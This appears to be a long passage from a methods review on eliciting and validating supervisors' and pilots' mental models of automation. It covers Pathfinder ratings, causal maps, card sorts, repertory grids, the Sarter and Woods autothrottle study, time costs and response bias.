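Of the methods compared, similarity ratings, which include pairwise relatedness ratings, predict process best and performance worst. Dechurch and Mesmer-Magnus explain this by distinguishing content (what people know or think) from structure (how they connect it). A questionnaire with answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" records only content, while ratings, maps and sorts record some of the structure. In their view, process depends on structure, while performance depends on both. Other figures in the same analysis support this. Pathfinder networks correlated at 0.31 with both outcomes, whereas measures that ignored structure correlated at 0.05 with process and 0.32 with performance.

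The explanation is plausible, because team members who organise their knowledge alike should find it easier to anticipate one another. But the reversal may not be real. Each figure comes from different studies, so the teams and their tasks differed as well as the methods. The average for questionnaires was −0.05, but Dechurch and Mesmer-Magnus estimated that the middle 80 per cent of true correlations ran from −0.52 to 0.43, so some questionnaires probably predicted good process and others bad.

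The gap between 0.27 and 0.17 is also less certain than the paper makes it look. Its 90 per cent confidence interval for similarity ratings runs from 0.27 to 0.27, because the six studies varied no more than chance would predict. But with 271 teams, sampling error alone gives the uncorrected correlation a 95 per cent interval of about 0.13 to 0.35. The interval for concept maps and card sorts is about 0.03 to 0.29, so the two overlap a great deal. Dechurch and Mesmer-Magnus themselves advise against fine comparisons between methods until more studies are available.

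The figure of 0.56 is weak evidence in favor of maps. The uncorrected correlation from those 47 teams was 0.50, and the true value could be anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.69. The category also covers any method in which people supplied the content of their own models, not just causal mapping. The analysis doesn't separate card sorts from concept maps, and it has no category for repertory grids. Of the four methods compared here, only pairwise ratings have anything close to a figure of their own.

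A larger problem for research on supervisors is that all these correlations are about sharedness. Dechurch and Mesmer-Magnus excluded studies that measured only accuracy or reported results only for individuals. Pilots can share a false belief about the autothrottle, and their agreement would not help them if their speed began to fall. Sharedness can also help team members coordinate without talking, a benefit that doesn't apply to an operator working alone in a control room.

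### Adding accuracy

Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, measured the sharedness and accuracy of mental models in 71 combat teams of the Singapore Army. The 548 soldiers and team leaders rated 182 pairs of statements. Half the pairs were about taskwork, meaning procedures and equipment, and half were about teamwork, such as trust and communication. They turned the ratings into Pathfinder networks and used the average of three army captains' ratings as the referent for accuracy.

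Three weeks later, each team spent a day in the jungle on six exercises, such as laying an ambush and evacuating casualties, and trained assessors rated its efficiency and the quality of its work. Measuring performance afterwards makes the study more convincing than the city-game study by Resick and colleagues, in which the teams' experience of the earthquake could have shaped their answers.

| Correlation with assessed performance | Similarity within the team | Closeness to the captains |
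|---|---|---|
| Taskwork networks | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Teamwork networks | 0.21 | 0.23 |

Accuracy seems to matter more than similarity for taskwork, but a gap of this size could easily arise by chance in 71 teams. However, when Lim and Klein entered both scores together and allowed for differences between the three battalions, similarity had the larger weight, 0.32 against 0.19. They used one-tailed tests, and the weight for accuracy would not be significant in a two-tailed test (*p* is about 0.10). The two scores correlated at 0.57, which makes their effects hard to separate. Together they accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in performance beyond the differences between battalions.

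Lim and Klein review earlier studies of the accuracy of mental models, which had reached contradictory results. One found that teams with more accurate models performed better, and another found no significant link. A third found no direct link, but its teams did best when they shared a high-quality model of teamwork.

The combat study is good evidence that relatedness ratings can predict how well people do a real job some weeks later. But its statements included "Team members trust each other" and "The team is highly effective", and none described what a machine does in a particular mode. Lim and Klein point out that their ratings did not capture beliefs about causes, and suggest that measuring those beliefs might predict performance better.

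In 2005, Smith-Jentsch, Mathieu and Kraiger extended this research to air traffic controllers, again studying teams. Controllers' work is closer to supervision than an infantry exercise is. Lim and Klein list the study among those that found benefits from team mental models, and Munoz Galvez praises its careful choice of items.

Munoz Galvez tested whether results from teams carry over to individuals. 243 people operated a simulated oil-rig search and rescue, both alone and in one of 81 three-person teams. Mental models were about as closely related to performance in teams as when people worked alone. Munoz Galvez had expected a closer relationship for individuals, since a team can fail for reasons unrelated to what its members know. This result makes the team studies somewhat more relevant to individual supervisors, at least where those studies measured accuracy.

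### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Ratings from assessors show who performed well, but not which false belief caused a mistake. To find that out, a researcher can put supervisors in a situation where the belief makes a difference. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, did this with 20 airline pilots and the flight management system of a Boeing 737-300. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits. The other six had nearly finished their training on the aircraft.

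Each pilot spent about an hour flying from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Sarter and Woods had already surveyed pilots and watched them train, so they knew which parts of the system caused trouble. With a flight instructor, they chose events that would expose each kind of problem, rather than relying on a realistic flight to reveal them. The instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer recorded what the pilot did. In quiet phases of the flight, the pilots also answered questions about what the automation would do next, or what it would do in situations that there was no time to simulate.

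Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The pilots did much worse in unusual situations and on questions about modes.

| Situation or question | What the pilots said |
|---|---|
| Abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 4 of 20 said at once that they would disconnect the autothrottle |
| Which autothrottle modes the display would show during takeoff | 5 of 20 named both main ones |
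| The height at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 of 20 knew it |
| How to leave the automatic approach mode once it is following the radio beams to the runway | 3 of 20 knew all three ways, and 7 knew none |
| How the system holds the target speed in each of two kinds of automatic descent | 9 of 20 knew for one kind and 8 for the other |
| What happens if the radio beam that guides the descent fails | 54% knew for a failure at about 3,000 feet, and 15% for one below 1,500 feet |

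No whole number of pilots out of 20 gives 54 per cent. Both percentages in the last row fit a group of 13, so some pilots probably did not answer. Even 20 pilots is a small sample. If 80 per cent of them overlook the autothrottle when abandoning a takeoff, the true share among similar pilots could be anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent.

The takeoff question, like the Asiana crash, concerns whether pilots know when an autothrottle will take over again. Below 64 knots, this aircraft's autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back. Most of the pilots in the study didn't expect this. The Asiana pilot made the opposite mistake, expecting an autothrottle to take over again when it would not. Some pilots in the study argued afterwards that they could have held the levers back. Sarter and Woods doubted this, because a pilot who doesn't foresee the movement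 is unlikely to be ready to stop it. But the pilots only described what they would do, so the study didn't test whether they could have stopped the levers.

Trainees and experienced pilots differed greatly on only three tasks. For instance, five of the six trainees could not describe how to program a descent from cruising height to avoid other traffic, while no experienced pilot had trouble with it. Trainees also forgot more often to switch on a mode after entering new targets for it. Some pilots were unaware of gaps in their knowledge, and one remarked, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots seldom correct their mental models on the job because the displays give them little feedback and situations that would reveal the errors are rare.

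### Knowledge that comes only when prompted

Three of the pilots who forgot the autothrottle realised their mistake as soon as the researchers asked whether they would disconnect it. They had the knowledge but did not use it when the situation called for it. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge.

Inert knowledge is a serious problem for all four elicitation methods when the researcher supplies the concepts. A card labelled "autothrottle" next to one labelled "abandoned takeoff" prompts a pilot much as the researchers' question did. The three pilots might well have put the cards together, rated the pair highly or drawn the right arrow, and a researcher would then have credited them with knowledge they had just failed to use. Written tests, including the true-or-false questions in the NASA study, have the same weakness. A supervisor's poor result on such a task may therefore be more informative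 than a good one.

People can also act correctly without understanding the system. One of the four pilots who disconnected the autothrottle did so because he thought it was standard procedure, and he didn't know what would happen if he left it connected. A study that recorded only actions would have counted him as understanding the system. He would probably cope with an ordinary abandoned takeoff, but might not recognise the same problem in a situation where he had no procedure to follow.

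Predictions are therefore a better criterion for a mental model than actions alone. The researcher can pause the simulation just before an event, ask the pilot what the automation will do next and why, then resume and record the response. If the pilot predicts correctly but responds wrongly, the problem probably lies in skill, attention or time pressure. A pilot who responds correctly after a wrong prediction may be following a rule without understanding it. The question may alert pilots to the event, so some should face the same event without the pause or question. Asking for the prediction as a probability would also reveal confident mistakes, which Sheridan's mismatch measure penalises heavily.

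### Checking one belief at a time

Sarter and Woods didn't use ratings, maps, sorts or grids with their pilots, so their study provides a good criterion but doesn't test those methods against it. Suppose a researcher tests causal mapping against this criterion with 40 pilots. The researcher checks each pilot's map for a minus arrow from "HOLD mode" to "automatic speed control". Some weeks later, each pilot flies an approach in a simulator and predicts what the autothrottle will do in HOLD.

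| | Right prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow on the map | 12 | 4 |
| No arrow on the map | 6 | 18 |

In these invented results, the arrow is missing from the maps of 18 of the 22 pilots who predict wrongly (82 per cent) and 6 of the 18 who predict correctly. An airline could use these figures to decide whether the map is good enough to choose pilots for a briefing. It could not use a correlation between overall map accuracy and overall performance for this, because a pilot can score well on the whole map and still be wrong about HOLD.

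The time between the two tasks matters, because mapping may prompt pilots to think about HOLD for the first time, and the simulator will teach them how it works. Lim and Klein's three-week gap seems a sensible one to follow. The map should come first, since the simulator would probably change the pilots' beliefs more than mapping would.

A study of this kind needs more people than most have had. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, a researcher needs about 85 supervisors. With 20, the correlation would have to be about 0.6. Experienced supervisors also tend to differ less from one another than students do, which lowers the correlation further. If *r* is the correlation in a mixed group, and *u* is the spread of scores among the supervisors divided by the spread in the mixed group, the correlation to expect among the supervisors is

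*r*ᵤ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

A measure that correlates at 0.40 with performance among students would correlate at only about 0.21 among pilots whose scores vary half as much. A weak result among working pilots may reflect their shared training more than a fault in the measure.

Researchers can sometimes check beliefs without asking for predictions. Munoz Galvez recorded what people did in the rescue simulation, such as using two platforms together to put out a fire, and matched each action to a link in their Pathfinder networks. Researchers could do the same in a cockpit by checking whether pilots who connect HOLD with a loss of speed control look at the airspeed more often after they move the thrust levers.

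## Time cost and the kinds of knowledge each method reaches

In a study with 85 supervisors, adding half an hour to each session takes up more than 40 hours of the supervisors' time. A short task can still be a poor use of time if it elicits little knowledge or the wrong kind. Some of the most direct comparisons of the time methods take and the knowledge they yield come from researchers who built expert systems (computer programs that imitate a specialist's decisions), mainly in the 1980s and 1990s.

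### Counting the judgments

The number of answers a supervisor has to give depends on the task and on the length of the list.

| Task | 8 concepts | 15 concepts | 20 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One card sort | 8 placements | 15 placements | 20 placements |
| Pairwise ratings | 28 | 105 | 190 |
| Causal matrix | 56 | 210 | 380 |
| Repertory grid with ten constructs | 80 ratings, plus the interview | 150 ratings, plus the interview | 200 ratings, plus the interview |

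The last row treats every concept as an element. Freehand causal mapping has no fixed count because supervisors draw as many arrows as they like.

Rating all pairs of 8, 15 or 20 concepts would take roughly 5, 17 or 31 minutes at the pace of Johnson and Goldsmith's students, about ten seconds a pair. A causal matrix would take 9, 34 or 62 minutes at that pace, and probably longer, because participants must give both a sign and a strength for each cell. Freehand mapping can be quicker than a matrix. The Lake Victoria fishers averaged 23 minutes with 15 pictures.

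People sorting 50 banking terms spent about 15 seconds on each card, so 20 cards would take about five minutes. The time saved over pairwise rating soon shrinks if the sort is repeated. Seven sorts of 20 cards require 140 placements, not far short of the 190 ratings needed to compare every pair.

Repertory grids vary the most in how long they take. In an experiment by Nicholson (1992), in *Knowledge Acquisition for Knowledge-Based Systems*, volunteers needed about 22 minutes to name eight everyday objects, produce constructs and rate the objects on a computer. The control engineers' interviews, with 21 elements and laddering, took one to two hours.

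### The researcher's hours

The participant's time is only part of the time each method takes. Leu and Abbass (2018), in *A Multi-Disciplinary Review of Knowledge Acquisition Methods*, found broad agreement that knowledge acquisition has three stages, which many researchers call elicitation, analysis and representation. The participant is needed only for elicitation. Software can turn a set of ratings into a network almost instantly, but someone has to merge the constructs from different people's grids and transcribe and code interviews.

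Preparation adds time before the first session. For ratings, matrices and card sorts, the researcher needs a good list of concepts, which may require interviews, while a repertory grid needs only the elements.

| Researcher's hours | Pairwise ratings | Repertory grids |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 20 | 5 |
| Session, per supervisor | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Analysis, per supervisor | 0.1 | 2 |
| Total for 5 supervisors | 23 | 22.5 |
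| Total for 40 supervisors | 44 | 145 |

Grids take slightly less time than ratings for five supervisors, but more than three times as long for 40. A researcher who already has a tested list of concepts would save most of the 20 hours, and ratings would then take less time even for five.

### Rules per minute

A group at Nottingham University ran a long series of experiments on how best to get knowledge out of experts. Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow (1999), in *The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods*, explain how the group measured efficiency. The researchers rewrote everything an expert conveyed as if-then rules in plain English, counted the conditions in the rules, and divided by the time spent:

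gain per minute = conditions / (minutes in the session + minutes transcribing and coding).

This measure favours tasks with structured answers. Suppose an interview lasts 40 minutes, takes two hours to transcribe and code, and yields 60 conditions. Its gain is 60/160, or 0.38 conditions a minute. A card sort that takes 20 minutes, plus ten for coding, and yields 30 conditions has a gain of 1.0, so it looks far more efficient even though it yields half as many conditions.

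The ranking is also sensitive to which tasks are counted and how long they take. The group generally left out preparation, such as making the materials and learning enough about the subject to run the session. If the researcher needed a 30-minute interview to find out what to write on the cards, the sort's gain falls to 0.5. If software cuts the interview's transcription and coding to 20 minutes, its gain rises to 1.0. Much of the case against interviews in these experiments was based on the time spent on clerical work, which is now much faster than in the 1980s, although someone still has to check the result.

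The number of conditions is a doubtful measure of yield as well. In an example from Shadbolt's *Eliciting Expertise*, a geologist sorted 18 rocks seven times, by properties such as grain size, colour and density. The resulting rule for andesite has seven conditions, but two would have identified it, because andesite is the only fine-grained rock of medium density in the geologist's sorts. Shadbolt acknowledges that many of the conditions in such rules may be redundant, so counting them can overstate the yield. The seven sorts also failed to separate dunite, lherzolite and peridotite, which went into the same pile every time.

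### Interviews, sorts and thinking aloud

Schweickert, Burton and colleagues (1987), in *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*, used a structured interview, a card sort and a version of "twenty questions" to elicit knowledge about choosing lighting for industrial inspection. In twenty questions, the researchers inferred rules from the information the expert asked for. The interview and twenty questions produced about the same number of rules, and the card sort produced fewer. Two researchers independently extracted rules from the records of the interview and twenty questions, and agreed slightly more often about the interview. A smaller share of the rules from twenty questions could go into the finished expert system.

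The researchers then posted the agreed rules to the expert, who marked each as right, wrong or needing change. The share she accepted did not differ noticeably between the three techniques, so the rules from the card sort were about as sound as the others, although it yielded less. However, the comparison involved only one expert, and her approval shows that she recognised the rules as correct, not that she used them.

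*The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques* (Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1990) compared structured interviews, card sorts, laddering and thinking aloud, in which people describe their reasoning while they solve a problem. The participants were eight archaeologists who specialised in flint tools and eight who specialised in pottery. Thinking aloud was the least efficient technique. According to Shadbolt and colleagues, it eventually captured a large amount of knowledge, including some that was hard to get in other ways, but took a great deal of time.

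The study's design makes the ranking less secure. Each archaeologist first had an interview or thought aloud, then did a card sort or laddering. If the researchers divided the archaeologists equally, only four people used any one technique on each subject. Card sorting and laddering also always came second, and the experts' practice at putting their knowledge into words in the first session may have helped.

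Shadbolt and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with 32 geology students, in which each student's answers in a single session covered only about 30 per cent of what a complete set of rules needed. The students who thought aloud nevertheless made very few mistakes in identifying rocks, so they evidently knew far more than they said. Researchers studying supervisors should therefore not treat everything missing from an interview as a gap in the person's knowledge.

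Pooling several people's answers gives much better coverage. If each student's 30 per cent were a random selection, five students would together cover about 83 per cent. Real students probably mention many of the same things, so reaching that figure would take more of them. Pooled interviews are therefore a good way to build a list of concepts.

Burton and colleagues also tried the techniques on people who knew nothing about the subject, and these people produced plausible sets of rules from common sense alone. A supervisor could likewise produce a sensible-looking map of an autopilot they had never used, so a researcher should ask how much experience each supervisor has with the system.

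### Grids against other methods

*Requirements elicitation with indirect knowledge elicitation techniques* (Hudlicka, 1996) reports the comparison closest to aviation, a case study that looked for indicators for airline safety inspectors to use. Repertory grids produced all the attributes that multidimensional scaling and hierarchical clustering did, were easy to use in the field, and gave useful results without complex analysis.

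Part of this advantage is built in, because people name the distinctions in a grid themselves. Hudlicka counted attributes, not links between concepts, so the result does not show that grids would reveal every relation in a set of pairwise ratings.

Nicholson compared grids with asking people directly. In the direct method, participants listed the categories and the attributes that distinguish them, then described examples. Software ran both methods without an interviewer, derived rules from the answers and checked how often the rules classified test cases as the participant did. Of 32 volunteers, 22 completed both methods, at least a week apart.

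| Average minutes | Repertory grid | Direct method |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the objects or categories | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Producing constructs or attributes | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Rating the objects or describing examples | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| Deriving the rules (by computer) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Classifying test cases | 13.9 | 10.7 |
| Total | 36.1 | 31.1 |

The rules from the grids agreed with the participants in 72 per cent of test cases, and those from the direct method in 77 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant. Nicholson concluded that the two methods were equally accurate but that grids required more effort.

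In a study of supervisors, grids may add less than the five minutes they added overall. Without the classification of test cases, which a study of mental models could leave out, grids took less than two minutes longer than the direct method. The gap also depended on session order. Among people doing their first session, grids took 36.7 minutes and the direct method 35.6. In the second session, grids took 35.5 minutes and the direct method only 26.7. The first-session figures are more relevant to a researcher who sees each supervisor once, although each comes from only half the participants.

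Nicholson also found faults in the procedure that better software could correct. The program kept presenting similar sets of three when only a few objects were left to distinguish, and the grids tended to produce negative constructs such as "non-metallic / metallic", which can be slower for people to use later.

A task's design may matter more than whether it runs on a computer. In *A comparison of sorting techniques in knowledge acquisition*, Rugg, Corbridge and colleagues found no significant differences in the types of knowledge elicited when people sorted real items, cards or on-screen labels. Sorting on a screen saves the researcher from copying down the piles.

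All these researchers wanted rules for expert systems, not an account of what supervisors believe. Developers remove false rules from an expert system, but in a study of supervisors a false rule may be the most important finding. Shadbolt and colleagues make the related point that counting a system's rules does not show whether they amount to a model of how the expert thinks. These experiments therefore help in estimating time and effort, but they do not show which method is best at finding dangerous misunderstandings.

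### Facts, steps, causes and unspoken skills

The methods may also reach different kinds of knowledge. Declarative knowledge is knowing facts, such as that HOLD is an autothrottle mode. Procedural knowledge is knowing how to do something, such as restore automatic speed control. Causal knowledge is knowing what causes or prevents something, and under what conditions. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot easily put into words, as when a pilot senses from the sound of the engines that thrust is too low.

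These kinds overlap, but a pilot may know the steps for restoring speed control without knowing why they work. Burge's *Knowledge Elicitation Tool Classification* uses finer categories, grouping methods by whether they obtain procedures, problem-solving strategies, goals, classifications, relationships or evaluations.

According to Nicholson, the Nottingham group's results did not support its 1987 expectation that interviews and thinking aloud would bring out procedural knowledge, and card sorts and laddering declarative knowledge. The test may not have been fair, because identifying a rock involves few steps, and rewriting every answer as an if-then rule tends to hide the difference between a fact and a step. Still, researchers should not assume that a method has reached procedural knowledge just because textbooks describe it that way.

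Tacit knowledge is the hardest to reach. Shadbolt explains that a skill can become so automatic that experts say they don't know how they do it, or give a false reason for a correct decision. Fincher and Tenenberg say that card sorting elicits "semi-tacit" knowledge, perhaps because people can group things before they can explain the grouping. Cards can also show pictures, so a pilot could sort photographs of cockpit displays into "normal" and "something is wrong" before trying to explain how they recognized the problem.

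### A mode that disengages silently

Suppose an autopilot's route-following mode disengages whenever the satellite position signal becomes unreliable. No warning sounds, but a small label on the display changes, and the aircraft continues on its current heading. A supervisor knows that the mode needs the signal but wrongly believes a warning tone sounds whenever the mode disengages.

| Method | What it could reveal | What it would probably miss |
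|---|---|---|
| Pairwise ratings | the supervisor connects route following with the signal and with the warning tone | whether the supervisor expects the tone or knows that it will not sound |
| Causal mapping | a correct minus arrow from "unreliable signal" to "route following", and a false plus arrow from "disengagement" to "warning tone" | the order of events, and where the supervisor would look |
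| Card sorting | the supervisor puts route following in a pile labelled "sounds a warning when it disengages" | what makes the mode disengage, and what the aircraft does next |
| Repertory grid | a false rating on "warns me / gives no warning" | the condition that makes the mode disengage |
| Thinking aloud in a simulator | whether the supervisor notices the label, and what he or she does about it | beliefs the supervisor doesn't mention, and faults that are not in the simulation |
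| Interview about a past incident | the signs the supervisor noticed and how he or she interpreted them | any disengagement that the supervisor never noticed |
| Prediction task | the supervisor expects a tone | the reason for the belief, unless the researcher asks |

Ratings, maps and sorts can expose the false belief that every mode sounds a warning when it disengages only if the warning tone is on the list or in the label of a pile. A grid lets the supervisor raise the subject, but someone who holds this belief has no reason to distinguish modes by whether they sound a warning. The researcher can reduce the risk of missing the belief by checking the design documents for every way a mode can disengage and adding the warnings, or their absence, to the list.

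### Interviews about real interventions

When supervisors describe something that happened to them, they mention conditions and events that a list of concepts leaves out. For *Avoiding automation surprise* (2025), Grindley, Phillips and colleagues interviewed nine pilots of medium and large drones, five serving in the Royal Air Force and four working for commercial operators, about interventions during highly automated flight. Each described one intervention that the pilot had started and one that the system had started. After each account, the researcher asked what the pilots knew, what they did and what was happening around them.

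Each session took about an hour and a half, so the nine sessions took about as long as 26 people would need to rate 20 concepts. The interviews also required more work afterwards. A researcher corrected the software-generated transcripts against the recordings, then coded them with an existing handbook, producing about 220 coded references per pilot. A second researcher coded about a tenth of the material, and the two agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.51).

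The interviews produced evidence that a rating task could not, because the researchers could ask pilots what had alerted them to a failure. This matters a great deal for silent failures. In three of the nine events in which pilots stepped in, the system had not yet reported the failure. The pilots most often talked about what the displays showed.

But the pilots said less about their expectations. The researchers classified 1,032 references under the surrounding world, 679 under actions and 277 under "schema", the category for prior knowledge and experience. A study of mental models would need more questions about what the pilot thought the automation would do next. The pilots also chose the events, and the researchers asked for ones that had not ended badly, so the accounts may overrepresent problems that pilots noticed in time.

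The critical decision method is a longer interview of this kind, typically lasting around two hours according to Shadbolt. The researcher goes back through one incident three times, first to establish the order of events, then to find out what the person noticed and thought, and finally to ask what might have happened if things had been different. The last questions are especially useful for causal knowledge. The method works less well when incidents have merged in a busy operator's memory, or when the operator handled only part of the problem and never learned how it ended.

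People who think aloud describe their reasoning as they work, so they don't have to remember it later. However, there is time for only a few problems, and talking may interfere with the task. Shadbolt compares this with drivers who drive worse when they attend consciously to every action. In a simulator, the researcher can instead record supervisors working in silence and ask them to comment as they watch the recording, although they may then give reasons that did not occur to them at the time.

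### Asking for predictions

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) includes a table of the strengths and weaknesses of methods for studying people's mental models of AI systems. The table is now a useful record of what researchers thought before AI agents became common. In their view, researchers can learn about concepts from card sorting, but little about events or processes. They considered diagrams richer, because the links can mean more than similarity, but slower to make. Thinking aloud provides detail but produces long transcripts, and the value of a structured interview depends heavily on the interviewer's skill.

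The table contains no times or measures of accuracy, so these are expert opinions. Hoffman and colleagues left out repertory grids and treated Pathfinder as a form of card sorting, although the two tasks make different demands. They also cited Evans and colleagues (2001), apparently the driving study, as evidence that different methods can converge, but that study found very little agreement between the methods.

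Hoffman and colleagues described prediction tasks, in which the researcher presents a situation and asks what the system will do, as a "quick window" into mental models. They recommended that participants also rate their confidence and explain their answers, since someone can predict correctly for the wrong reason. Coding the explanations takes back some of the time saved. The researcher also needs a good reason for choosing particular situations, because ten questions about routine flight would reveal little about how participants understand a silent disengagement.

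Hoffman and colleagues advised using more than one method, and two older studies they cite show why. In one, people who drew better diagrams of a system were not better at predicting its behavior. In the other, people controlled a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it.

One suggestion for saving time was to give the mental-model tasks to only 10 or 12 participants. If the quality of their models correlated with their performance, later studies could measure performance alone. That sample is too small to settle the question, because with 12 people a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, well above most correlations found in this field.

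### Which pairings fill which gaps

The best reason to add a second method is that it reaches knowledge the first cannot. In the Nottingham experiments, card sorts and laddering tended to bring out knowledge that complemented what interviews and thinking aloud produced. Sherlock and Rugg (2003), in *Using laddering and on-line self-report to elicit design rationale for software*, studied how people explain the design of web pages. They concluded that combining laddering with a running commentary brought out issues that either method alone would probably have missed.

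For most purposes, a card sort would be more useful combined with thinking aloud in a simulator than with pairwise ratings, because sorts and ratings both show mainly which concepts go together. The sort covers the whole system quickly, and the simulation shows the order in which the supervisor notices things and acts on them.

Grids and causal maps also complement each other. If a grid shows that a supervisor distinguishes modes that "warn me" from modes that "give no warning", a causal map can record what triggers each warning. The construct would first need rewording, for example as "chance of a warning".

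Asking people to make predictions as well as draw a causal map can reveal inert knowledge, which they can state but don't apply. For example, someone may draw the correct arrow from the position signal to route following but not predict that the mode will disengage when the signal fails.

Interviews about past incidents are most useful before any of these tasks, because they supply concepts and realistic situations. Shadbolt recommends audio-recording card sorts and similar tasks too, because people comment on and qualify their answers as they work. He also warns against choosing methods by asking experts which they prefer. People may feel they are doing badly at an unfamiliar task such as sorting even when it yields as much information as an interview.

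A session can combine methods and still be short. Sorting 20 cards takes about five minutes, and ten predictions at a minute and a half each would take another 15. Together they would take less time than rating all 190 pairs of the same concepts. The predictions should come first, so that the cards do not prompt the answers.

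## Response bias and how to detect it

Supervisors can show what they believe in each task, but the task, the researcher or the setting can also change their answers. In *Models of models*, Revell and Stanton (2012) depicted these influences as rings that build up around a mental model as it passes from one person to the next.

Revell, in a doctoral thesis on home heating, applies the idea to interviews that Kempton published in 1986. Some householders thought a thermostat worked like a valve, so that a higher setting made the furnace burn harder. Others thought it switched the furnace on and off to keep the house at a chosen temperature. Past experience affected what each householder believed, and the social situation affected what they said. Many seemed unsure, which Kempton put down to embarrassment about gaps in their knowledge. His questions influenced which beliefs they expressed, and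 his own background influenced how he interpreted them. A transcript adds another ring of bias, because whoever reads it later can't ask the householder what a remark meant.

A pilot's belief about an autothrottle passes through the same rings before it appears in a published paper. Revell's account of the rings helps researchers look for distortions but doesn't say how large they are, and Revell acknowledges that it still needs a catalogue of the biases that affect particular methods. Other research covers some of these biases better than others. Psychologists have studied careless answers to questionnaires in detail, but much less is known about how supervisors answer when a regulator might see the results.

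### Suggestions from lists and interviewers

A supplied list can lead supervisors to report links they had never considered. This may be partly why the Lake Victoria fishers' picture-based maps contained more causes than their interviews. The causal matrix is probably the task most prone to this bias, because supervisors have to fill in every cell, even when they have no opinion about the link. The matrix also produced more elaborate maps than freehand drawing. Repertory grids are probably the least prone, since supervisors supply the constructs themselves.

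One way to detect response bias is to ask supervisors what affects the automation before showing them the list of concepts, and to record which concepts they mention. The form should also offer "I have never thought about this" as an answer, so that a guess is not mistaken for a belief.

Interviewers can influence grids and laddering more, because they decide which answers to follow up. This is an inference from how the interviews work, as direct evidence is lacking. The nearest evidence is in Revell and Stanton's *The development of the Quick Association Check (QuACk)*, which describes an interview about home heating. Kempton had sometimes suggested analogies to householders, such as a gas stove. Revell and Stanton thought this might lead people to change their beliefs to fit the analogy, so they asked instead whether any other device worked in the same way. They later made the question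 optional, to remove the pressure to think of one.

Their interviewer also told participants that she was an expert in collecting data, not in heating, so that they would not read her expression as a sign that they were right or wrong. In the thesis, Revell describes avoiding information about how the heating devices worked, so participants had to explain everything. This would be harder with pilots, because an interviewer who knows nothing about HOLD may not notice that a pilot has left out the condition that matters.

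Van den Broek and colleagues note that differences in experience, nationality or race between interviewer and interviewee can also influence the answers, particularly on sensitive subjects. A junior pilot might well speak less freely to a senior training captain than to an outsider. To detect this effect, the researcher can randomly assign supervisors to two interviewers and compare the constructs each interviewer obtains. If only one interviewer's pilots keep mentioning warnings, that interviewer is probably the reason.

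### Careless answers and rating habits

People who are tired or bored may satisfice, giving answers that are just good enough. Kuric and colleagues explain that people find it tiring to sort many cards into categories they create themselves, and that those who lose interest may settle for acceptable groupings instead of looking for the best ones. Pairwise ratings and causal matrices are probably more prone to satisficing, because they require dozens or hundreds of very similar judgements.

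Careless answers are common in surveys. According to *Understanding professional development challenges of Chinese public health professionals*, Hong and colleagues found rates of 20 to 50 per cent in the articles they reviewed. Supervisors who sit down with a researcher may take more care than people filling in an online form. But Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024) point out in *Careless responding detection revisited* that inattention is especially likely when people have little motivation to take part, which may be true of operators whose employer sent them.

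*Detecting inattentive respondents by machine learning* cites a simulation by Credé in which random answers were enough to distort correlations when they made up 5 per cent of the data. *Careless Responding Threatens Factorial Analytic Results and Construct Validity of Personality Measure* explains that careless participants who answer at random may lower the correlations between items, while those who give the same answer to every item may raise them.

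In tasks for eliciting mental models, giving the same answer throughout can produce data that look valid. A supervisor who enters 0 in every cell of a causal matrix produces a blank map, which will score as close to almost anyone else's map on the distance ratio. Researchers therefore need checks for identical answers as well as for other careless responses.

- **Repeated items.** The researcher can present about a tenth of the pairs again later in the task. On a seven-point scale, two random answers to the same pair differ by 2.3 points on average. A few small differences mean little, since the NASA students gave different duplicate ratings for more than half their pairs.
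- **Decoy concepts.** With eight concepts, someone answering at random on a seven-point scale would rate five or more of a decoy's seven pairs 1 or 2 only about 2 per cent of the time. But someone who rates everything 1 would pass, so the list also needs a pair that everyone knows is closely related.
- **Time.** *Cross-cultural adjustment to the United States* flagged people who spent less than two seconds per survey item. At that speed, rating 190 pairs would take just over six minutes, compared with about half an hour at the pace of Johnson and Goldsmith's students. The right cut-off for supervisors is unknown, and experts may answer familiar pairs quickly.
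- **Absurd statements.** The same study included items such as "I have never used a computer" in an online survey. Anyone who did not disagree was probably not reading.

Careful people can also differ in how they use a scale. *Local but not global graph theoretic measures of semantic networks generalize* (Robinson, DeStefano and colleagues, 2023) notes that two people with the same knowledge may have different standards for calling things "highly similar". In four experiments with 70 people each, participants rated pairs of words and also arranged words on a screen so that related ones were close together. The words a person saw as related were fairly stable across the two tasks, but measures of the whole network, such as how tightly its concepts clustered, were less stable.

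The supervisor in the Pathfinder example rated the six pairs 6, 6, 6, 5, 3 and 2. Suppose a colleague holds the same views but uses only 7 for "related" and 1 for "unrelated", and so rates the pairs 7, 7, 7, 7, 1 and 1. Pathfinder keeps three links for the first supervisor and four for the colleague, so their similarity is 0.75 although they agree completely. Researchers should check how many scale points each supervisor used before they interpret a difference of this size. Robinson and colleagues studied simple everyday concepts, but their results are a good reason to look at particular links before drawing conclusions from the shape of the whole network.

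### The manual's answer

Supervisors may repeat what the manual says if they think management or a regulator could see their answers. This is inferred mainly from their incentives, because direct evidence from studies of mental models is lacking. The householders in Kempton's study seemed embarrassed even though they had no licence or job to lose.

*More than just noise* separates careless answering from social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. The distinction matters because guarded supervisors answer carefully, so they will pass every check for carelessness. They will also score very well in a study that compares their answers with the training material.

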